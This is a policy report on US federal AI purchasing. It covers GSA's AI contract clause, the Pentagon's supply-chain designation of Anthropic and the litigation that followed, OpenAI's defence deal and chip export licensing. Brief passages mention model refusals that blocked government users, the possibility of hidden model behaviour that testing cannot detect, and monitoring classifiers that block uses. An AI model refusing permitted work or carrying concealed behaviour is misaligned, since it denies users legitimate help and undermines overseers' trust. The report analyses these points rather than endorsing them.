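Will's account of the final clause mentions no new ban on refusals, which suggests that suppliers can still apply their own filters. According to Wiley, however, the final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. If an agency ordered work that a supplier's policy forbids, the supplier might have to choose between relaxing the policy and turning down the order.

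### Testing a model after buying it

All three versions of the clause give the government the right to run its own tests. Under the final version, it may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft also required suppliers to provide the tools to automate such tests.

The testing access in the March draft is weaker than what CAISI gets from developers under its voluntary agreements. The draft let the government test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", which means with its ordinary safeguards on. Testing would also come after the purchase, and usually after public release. An agency with an ordinary account could already run many of the same tests, though a contractual right prevents the supplier from objecting.

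One term in the March draft came closer to early access. It required a supplier to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one. Unlike the 30 days in President Trump's June order, this trial period did not have to come before anyone else got the model. A developer could have released the new version to the public on the first day of the trial, as long as agencies could keep using the old one for 30 days.

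Through the seven-day notice, the government learns about changes it might otherwise miss. The final clause requires notice of any change that materially increases bias, reduces safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified such a change, so agency staff could have been using the weaker version by the time the notice arrived. The Energy Department's clause requires advance notice, which gives officials time to object or test the new version first.

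Suppliers may find it hard to decide which changes to report. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, complained that the June draft's definition of a material change could cover almost any update, and that companies may update a single system many times a day. If suppliers reported everything, officials could easily overlook a notice about a guardrail. The final wording, which uses both "material" and "materially" in one sentence, reduces that risk but gives suppliers more room to leave changes unreported.

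Both drafts tied suspension to performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", so officials could act on a worrying test result without first proving a breach. They could also suspend a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A suspension stops only the government's use, and the developer can still sell the model to everyone else.

### Who would run the tests

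The March draft gave testing rights to "the Government" without naming a tester. Most agencies don't employ people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, but CAISI does. Under its memorandum with GSA, CAISI is to support evaluations for USAi, the platform where agencies try out models before adopting them.

Central testing would spare each agency from repeating the work, as FedRAMP does for cloud security. It could also help them learn from one another's purchases, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends they do more systematically.

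CAISI could also combine the two kinds of access. After testing a model without safeguards under its agreement with the developer, it could repeat the tests on USAi with the version that officials use. The difference would show how much protection the safeguards provide. Developers would have to consent if their agreements limit how CAISI may use the results.

The centre's time is the main constraint, because it has a small budget and would have to fit these tests around its existing national security work. The GSA clause also lists safety beside bias and "ideological content", with no order of priority. An administration that cared most about political neutrality could use up the testers' time on that and stay within its rights under the clause.

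### How far the duties reach

Most agencies get their models through another company, so the clause can affect developers only if contractors pass its duties on. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every firm that directly or indirectly provided the AI. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the company uses under standard online terms it cannot negotiate. The company would have had to vouch for the developer's compliance without any practical way to check it.

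GSA's June draft set separate flow-down terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties could still apply to firms that were not parties to the main contract.

Trade groups and companies disagreed about whom the clause should bind. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed with Nvidia, and the final clause applies to subcontractors only if they process, transmit or handle government data.

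That test makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but it may leave a gap in safety. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle the government's data, so the flow-down may not cover it. Yet the developer probably knows the most about how it tested the model and why it changed a guardrail. The contractor would have to get that information through its own commercial agreement.

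The final clause asks contractors to use their best efforts when vetting subcontractors, and they can show compliance partly through the subcontractors' own attestations. The Pentagon relied on similar statements from its suppliers until auditors found them unreliable. Contractors can protect themselves by asking for more than attestations, and Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises them to demand the same documents from model developers that the government demands from contractors. A large integrator may be able to insist on this, but a 200-person company probably can't.

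### Bargaining at a dollar an agency

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 deals were priced at $1, which leaves the government almost nothing to withhold and shrinks the penalties in the GSA clause. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay some of the cost of removing the model, but the final clause caps this at 25 per cent of the affected order, or 25 cents on a $1 order. Damages under the False Claims Act are three times the government's loss, so they would be $3 if the loss were only the price paid, although the penalty for each false claim would still apply.

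In the simple bargaining model, a firm that valued the deal only for its one-dollar price would reject any condition that cost more than that to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently expected to gain something else. They may have hoped that officials would get used to their products and buy more expensive versions later, or that government use would reassure private customers. They cannot count on training models on government data, because the GSA clause forbids it.

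The government's bargaining power therefore depends on future business. GAO reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, so a supplier dropped early could miss a growing market. GSA can threaten to remove suppliers from the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of approved suppliers and pre-negotiated terms. The March plan gave firms on the schedule 60 days to accept the new clause or lose access. GSA planned to add the final clause to the schedule on November 6, 2026.

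This threat is most serious for companies with large federal businesses. Palantir, one of the firms that dominate federal AI contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the June proposal, which suggests it expected the terms to hurt it. A frontier developer earning billions from private customers has less to lose, so GSA may influence it more through a contractor like Palantir than by threatening to cancel a one-dollar deal.

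The government has less to bargain over when a model's weights are public. GSA made an arrangement with Meta to encourage agencies to use Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so CAISI can test them without a contract.

### Industry objections and GSA's replies

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies objected most strongly to the neutrality principles and the treatment of openly published models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that resellers and integrators could not guarantee the neutrality of a model they had not built. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that every developer must choose its training data, so almost any model might appear to break a rule against introducing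 ideological judgments through that choice.

GSA gave way on much of this. The June draft would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles, but the final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. Tillipman welcomed the change in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) as recognition that the original requirement was unworkable. Contractors must still provide documents about neutrality testing on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that nobody knows what that phrase means and that officials could use it to exclude suppliers whose output they dislike.

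Secret benchmarks were another complaint. The Association for Competitive Technology accepted the case for keeping the exact questions secret, but asked for a general description of the tests, fixed when the contract is signed, and a reasonable period to correct any failure. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The association objected that the draft set no minimum time.

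The association's compromise seems reasonable. Secrecy is easiest to justify for tests of dangerous abilities, because the questions themselves may be hazardous. It's harder to justify for tests of neutrality, because a supplier can't aim for a standard that each official may interpret differently. The association also pointed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that officials might use vague terms to punish a company.

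The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers who publish their weights (PSC, 2026). GSA responded with a partial exemption. Contractors need not pass on the limits on foreign control to developers who publish a model's weights, code and training data, but they must do so for developers who publish only the weights. Developers of many leading open models publish only the weights, so the change helps academic projects more than it helps companies such as Meta.

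### Proposals to require a safety review

California began using purchasing rules for AI before most federal agencies did. In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up guidelines for buying generative AI. The guidelines, issued the following March, require bidders to disclose any generative AI in their products, and departments must assess the risks before signing a contract. The state can use this information to reject a product, but disclosure alone doesn't show whether the model is safe.

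Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making safety review a minimum condition of federal contracts. Neither the GSA clause nor the Energy Department's letter requires frontier models to be tested before release. To get useful access, the government would have to specify when testers receive a model and whether they also receive a version without safeguards. Otherwise a developer could pass the review by submitting a finished product that was already on sale.

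The condition would also need to cover models inside other companies' products. A developer might give up a one-dollar deal to avoid a month's delay, but a contractor with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal orders would have good reason to choose a model that had passed. However, the government might lose access to the best model if its developer refused the condition, which could be a serious loss for a security team trying to find flaws before attackers do.

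An agency could avoid that risk by starting with a scoring advantage for tested models. In its letter, the Energy Department already asks contracting officers to include "evaluation criteria addressing responsible AI and risk mitigation capability" in their solicitations. An officer could award points under those criteria to bidders whose models CAISI had tested before release.

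## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

GSA withdrew its ban on refusals after companies objected in public. The Pentagon had already made a similar demand of Anthropic in private, backed by much stronger threats. When Anthropic refused, the government used its power as a buyer against the developer's own safety limits, trying to end Anthropic's federal business and to stop every military supplier from dealing with the company.

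### From prototype to ultimatum

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was for prototypes.

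Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

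In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the company thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

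On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into policy with a strategy memo. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

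Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with any agency or military partner, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the armed forces to use, while the second implies that it is too important for them to lose.

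Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

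Agencies obeyed within hours. GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The public record doesn't show whether any of the stopped work was safety testing, but the agency has the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks.

The Pentagon prepared its formal case afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, calling Anthropic a "hostile party", and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would have wanted that contract if he believed his assessment.

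### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011 because it worried that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The defence secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones the department considered.

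The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and is broader. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and it adds extracting data and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product to the list of dangers. It also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure would be enough. The agency must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can delay both if national security urgently requires it.

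A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The 2011 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in a federal trial court in California, where it also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. It filed both cases on March 9.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Because of that ruling, contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but they could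 use it elsewhere.

The government's lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told Lin that the designation under the 2011 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude for civilian customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

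### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin found no record of anyone in the government raising a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

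Lin also held that the 2011 law covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth also did not explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

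One issue in the case was whether Anthropic could tamper with Claude. Michael first warned that the company might disable the model during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it on a classified system, the government argued that the company might secretly alter the next version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and that the Pentagon decides when to install it.

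The government's lawyers replied that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They had a point, because a tester can show that a model is able to break into a network but can't prove that it has no hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same doubt applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

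If testing can't settle the matter, the Pentagon has to rely partly on trust in its supplier, and it may then prefer developers who don't argue with it. Choosing suppliers that way would be a poor substitute for better testing, since an agreeable company can also ship a flawed model.

Lin rejected the claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

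### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority relied on Anthropic's public statements that it trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in a military operation then under way. The majority thought the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that the model would work when needed.

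The evidence in Lin's case makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals it describes were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander might reasonably worry about such a question during a battle.

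The majority then had to decide whether the statute covered restrictions like Anthropic's. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. In their view, neither word required bad intent, so a company that builds a model to refuse a task, even for good reasons, is arranging its design to deny a use. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.

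On this reading, nearly every frontier developer creates a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to exclude any of them, since an agency head must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary. But it lets officials choose which developer's safeguards to treat as a threat.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same words together with the law's history and concluded that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

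Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage, since everyone can see a limit written into a contract. But the phrase "any person" is broader than the 2011 law's "adversary", which partly explains why the two courts differ.

The difference in wording can't explain their disagreement about speech. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had found retaliation over the same weeks. The ultimatum of February 24 favours the majority, because Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. But the refusal alone doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from all military suppliers, or why he and the president wrote so much about its ideology. Anthropic's refusal probably started the punishment, and its public criticism probably made it harsher.

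On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which the company repeated its arguments about the statute and free speech. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by claiming urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and said this gave an American company less protection than courts give to alleged foreign terrorist groups. The panel had found that the Pentagon gave prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

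The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect.

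### What each side lost

Anthropic's executives predicted billions of dollars in lost sales, including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers had written to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

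Anthropic's revenue still grew, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was about 12 times that of a year earlier. The exclusion from defence contracts was in force throughout that quarter, so Anthropic could evidently grow without the Pentagon. But Lin had blocked the wider measures before they could do their full damage. A lasting ban on dealings with military suppliers would have been far more dangerous, because Anthropic depends on some of them for computing.

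Some losses may come later. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The Pentagon needed time to replace Claude. In March, military commanders reportedly depended on it so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Tillipman attributes this to the Washington Post, which also reported that Claude was proposing targets in Iran through Palantir's Maven system.

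That month the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The deadline fell at the start of September. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He had an incentive to present the change as a success, but he also admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic.

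Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's new Mythos model. Officials apparently did not want to go without it, even though the government was defending the exclusion in court at the time.

The Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic while Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. It gained more leverage as it brought in other suppliers, but it had already issued its threats by then.

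### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the deal "rushed" and said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has released parts of the contract but has not said what type it is. Altman published amendments three days after the announcement, following protests from AI workers and a boycott by some ChatGPT users.

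The table below compares the disclosed terms, as Tillipman reports them, with Anthropic's position.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two prohibited | Any lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | No "intentional" surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Existing law and Pentagon policy apply |
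| Intelligence agencies | Analysis of foreign intelligence allowed | Pentagon intelligence agencies need a new agreement |
| Changes in the law | Limits do not depend on the law | Refers to laws and policies "as they exist today" |
| Technical control | None once the model is on a classified system | OpenAI runs the safeguards in the cloud |

The surveillance clause prohibits less than it appears to. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included 500 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not intentionally watched any of them. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could negate the prohibition unless the contract also covers information collected by accident. The reference to applicable laws weakens the clause further, because the Pentagon will usually be the first to interpret those laws, and often the only one.

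The clause on autonomous weapons has the same weakness. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's policy, which would keep the current limits in place if the Pentagon later relaxed the rules, but outsiders can't check how the full text achieves this. On intelligence work, OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's if the Pentagon keeps to its assurance.

OpenAI defends the deal mainly by pointing to its "safety stack". It supplies the model only through the cloud, controls access and involves security-cleared staff. It can also run and update classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Tillipman thinks this may be the most valuable protection in the agreement, because a classifier can stop misuse as it happens, while a contract only gives the company grounds to object afterwards.

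But a classifier can enforce a limit only if it can detect a breach. A request to summarise 10,000 phone records may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans, and whether or not a court has approved the search. Supplying the model only through the cloud makes it hard to use inside a drone that loses its connection, but a connected system could still use it to choose targets. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a bitter rival writing on the day his company lost its government business. OpenAI's classifiers at least give it a way to act, which Anthropic lacked.

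For the same reason, OpenAI's arrangement fits the D.C. Circuit's definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well as Anthropic's did. OpenAI can change its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model, and those classifiers can deny a use by blocking a request. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI after warning that Anthropic might interfere with operations. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted the government's right to decide what is lawful.

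The published parts of the agreement don't settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would expect the lawful use to take priority over the safeguard. Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate safeguards it found annoying. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

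### The trouble with making rules by contract

Tillipman's main objection is that questions about surveillance and weapons should not depend on private contracts. A contract is negotiated privately, without the public debate that a statute requires in Congress, and binds only its two signatories. If Anthropic had kept its limits, the Pentagon could have bought the same capability from a developer without them. Hegseth reminded the company of this when he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

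Few people can read the terms. OpenAI published extracts, then revised the surveillance clause through a post by its chief executive. The public backlash improved the wording, but customers and protesters can object only to clauses they have seen. When a model is part of another company's product, the terms may be spread over several agreements. The limits on Claude in Maven, for example, depended partly on Anthropic's agreement with Palantir.

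Developers also have weak remedies if the government breaks its word. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier must usually keep working and seek money later. The law that governs such disputes doesn't cover other transaction agreements, like Anthropic's, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A developer could cancel the deal, but by then any misuse would already have happened. The reports about Claude suggest that in wartime the government might not let a developer cancel.

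Promises about testing have the same weaknesses. An agency that agreed not to use a new model until CAISI had tested it could later waive the delay, and the public might never know. But a contract can be useful while Congress does nothing. Anthropic's two limits remained in force for about two years by Lin's count, though only because nobody powerful wanted to remove them.

### The June memorandum on ending contracts

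On June 5, 2026, while Lin's order was still blocking the wider measures, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to drop firms whose pattern of conduct conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. This is a simpler way to drop a developer than using the supply-chain laws. The government can normally end a contract whenever it no longer wants the work, without showing that the supplier is dangerous or finding in writing that milder measures would fail, and the supplier usually can't keep the contract by suing. The memorandum's reach is also narrower, since ending a contract doesn't stop a company from selling to anyone else.

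A developer could still argue that an agency had ended its contract to punish it for speaking out. The First Amendment gives contractors some protection, although courts weigh their speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin thought that balancing test didn't apply to the measures against Anthropic, because they went far beyond a buyer's ordinary powers, but found that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. A quiet termination under the memorandum would be harder to challenge than Hegseth's announcement.

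The memorandum's effect on safety testing depends largely on what officials count as a pattern of conduct. An agency could use the memorandum against a developer that refused tests, but also against one that repeatedly refused to remove safeguards. A developer can't easily predict which kind of refusal an agency will care about more.

### A supplier's veto and a buyer's punishment

The Pentagon had good reason to object to a supplier's veto. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not Anthropic's executives, answer for how the country fights. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask permission. Such a call would be absurd if a missile were minutes away. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter vital technology is a risk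 even if the supplier never intends sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would rarely have restricted the Pentagon. The two sides were arguing about who would decide the unclear cases. If the military let each supplier decide them, it could end up with different rules for every model it used.

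But this is an argument for buying from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it eventually switched. The government replied that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from contractors' products. That is a fair concern, and it could justify telling contractors not to use Claude in weapons or classified systems, but not trying to stop them from doing any business with Anthropic.

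The harsher measures are likely to discourage safety work. Anthropic had tested its model, concluded that it was unfit for a particular use and told the customer. Buyers should want suppliers to do that, and a supplier that does should not lose all its other customers for it. In court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade groups said their members feared the same treatment.

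It is hard to measure how much has changed. Anthropic has kept speaking publicly, and OpenAI won a contract that includes safeguards. But a developer considering a new limit on military use now risks losing other customers as well as the contract. It can reduce that risk by leaving the limit out of the contract, or by not running the test that would show the limit was needed.

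## Chip licences for the Gulf and other third countries

Anthropic had plenty of other customers when the Pentagon threatened it. A Gulf state that wants to build a large AI data centre has fewer options, because American companies design most of the best chips and the US government decides which foreigners may have them. Since 2024 American officials have used chip licences to obtain security measures and investment from countries that are neither close allies nor under embargo, and to reward one of them for help in a war. None of the published terms requires anyone to submit a model for safety testing.

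### From threshold to penalty

A chip needs a licence only if it is powerful enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A second test covers some chips that score below 4,800 but have high performance for their size.

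The exporter must then consider where the chip is going, who will use it and for what, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains. The bureau's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence even for goods others can buy freely. American rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

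Exporters apply online, and the bureau estimates that submitting an application takes 29.7 minutes (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Collecting evidence about a foreign data centre and its customers can take far longer. The Commerce Department normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the government can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A condition might limit who can rent computing from the data centre, require regular reports or let American officials inspect the servers. Some shipments need no individual licence because they fit a licence exception, which gives permission in advance to anyone who meets its terms.

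Deliberately breaking the rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The bureau can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the deal, or $85 million for 1,700 H100s sold at $25,000 each. Losing the right to export would probably worry a chip maker more than these penalties. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) also cites General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone from dealing in goods they know were part of a violation. A company that services smuggled chips can therefore break the law without exporting anything. The bureau can also refuse the next shipment to a foreign buyer that American prosecutors may struggle to reach.

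### Microsoft as guarantor for G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials distrusted its links with Chinese companies such as Huawei and feared that chips or know-how sent to G42 would end up in China.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. G42 also promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments.

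This arrangement made Microsoft a kind of guarantor. Unlike an official in Washington, a company that runs the servers can see who rents them. Microsoft had good reason to watch closely because its own future licences depended on G42's conduct, but it also earned money from G42's growth, which could incline it to give a customer the benefit of the doubt. The word "responsibly" could cover safety testing, but neither company announced that government testers would get access to a model.

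Microsoft has published some of the few figures for chips in the Gulf. It said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. Licences it received that September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020, so it takes far fewer newer chips to provide the same computing power.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

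The Biden administration wanted a general system to replace one-off arrangements like this. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed data centres in some countries to apply for trusted status, which would let them receive chips without a new licence for each shipment. In January 2025 the bureau issued the much more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers.

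| Tier | Countries | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners | Chips with few restrictions |
| 2 | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland | About 1,700 H100s a year per company without a licence, and larger orders within a national cap of about 50,000 through 2027 |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Almost nothing, because the bureau would normally refuse a licence |

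A tier 2 government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Trusted operators could exceed the caps. A "national" operator could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years for data centres in an approved country. A "universal" operator, which had to come from a tier 1 country, could build anywhere outside tier 3 under a single authorisation, according to the bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in tier 1 and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country. An American operator also had to keep half of it in the United States. An American operator with a million chips, for example, could place up to 250,000 in tier 2, with no more than 70,000 of them in the UAE.

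In return for trusted status, operators had to protect their buildings and networks, vet staff and avoid depending on suppliers from embargoed countries. A national operator also had to be able to show that its chips had not left the country.

The rule introduced the first export controls on model weights. They applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting order. A company needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, and trusted operators had to store them securely.

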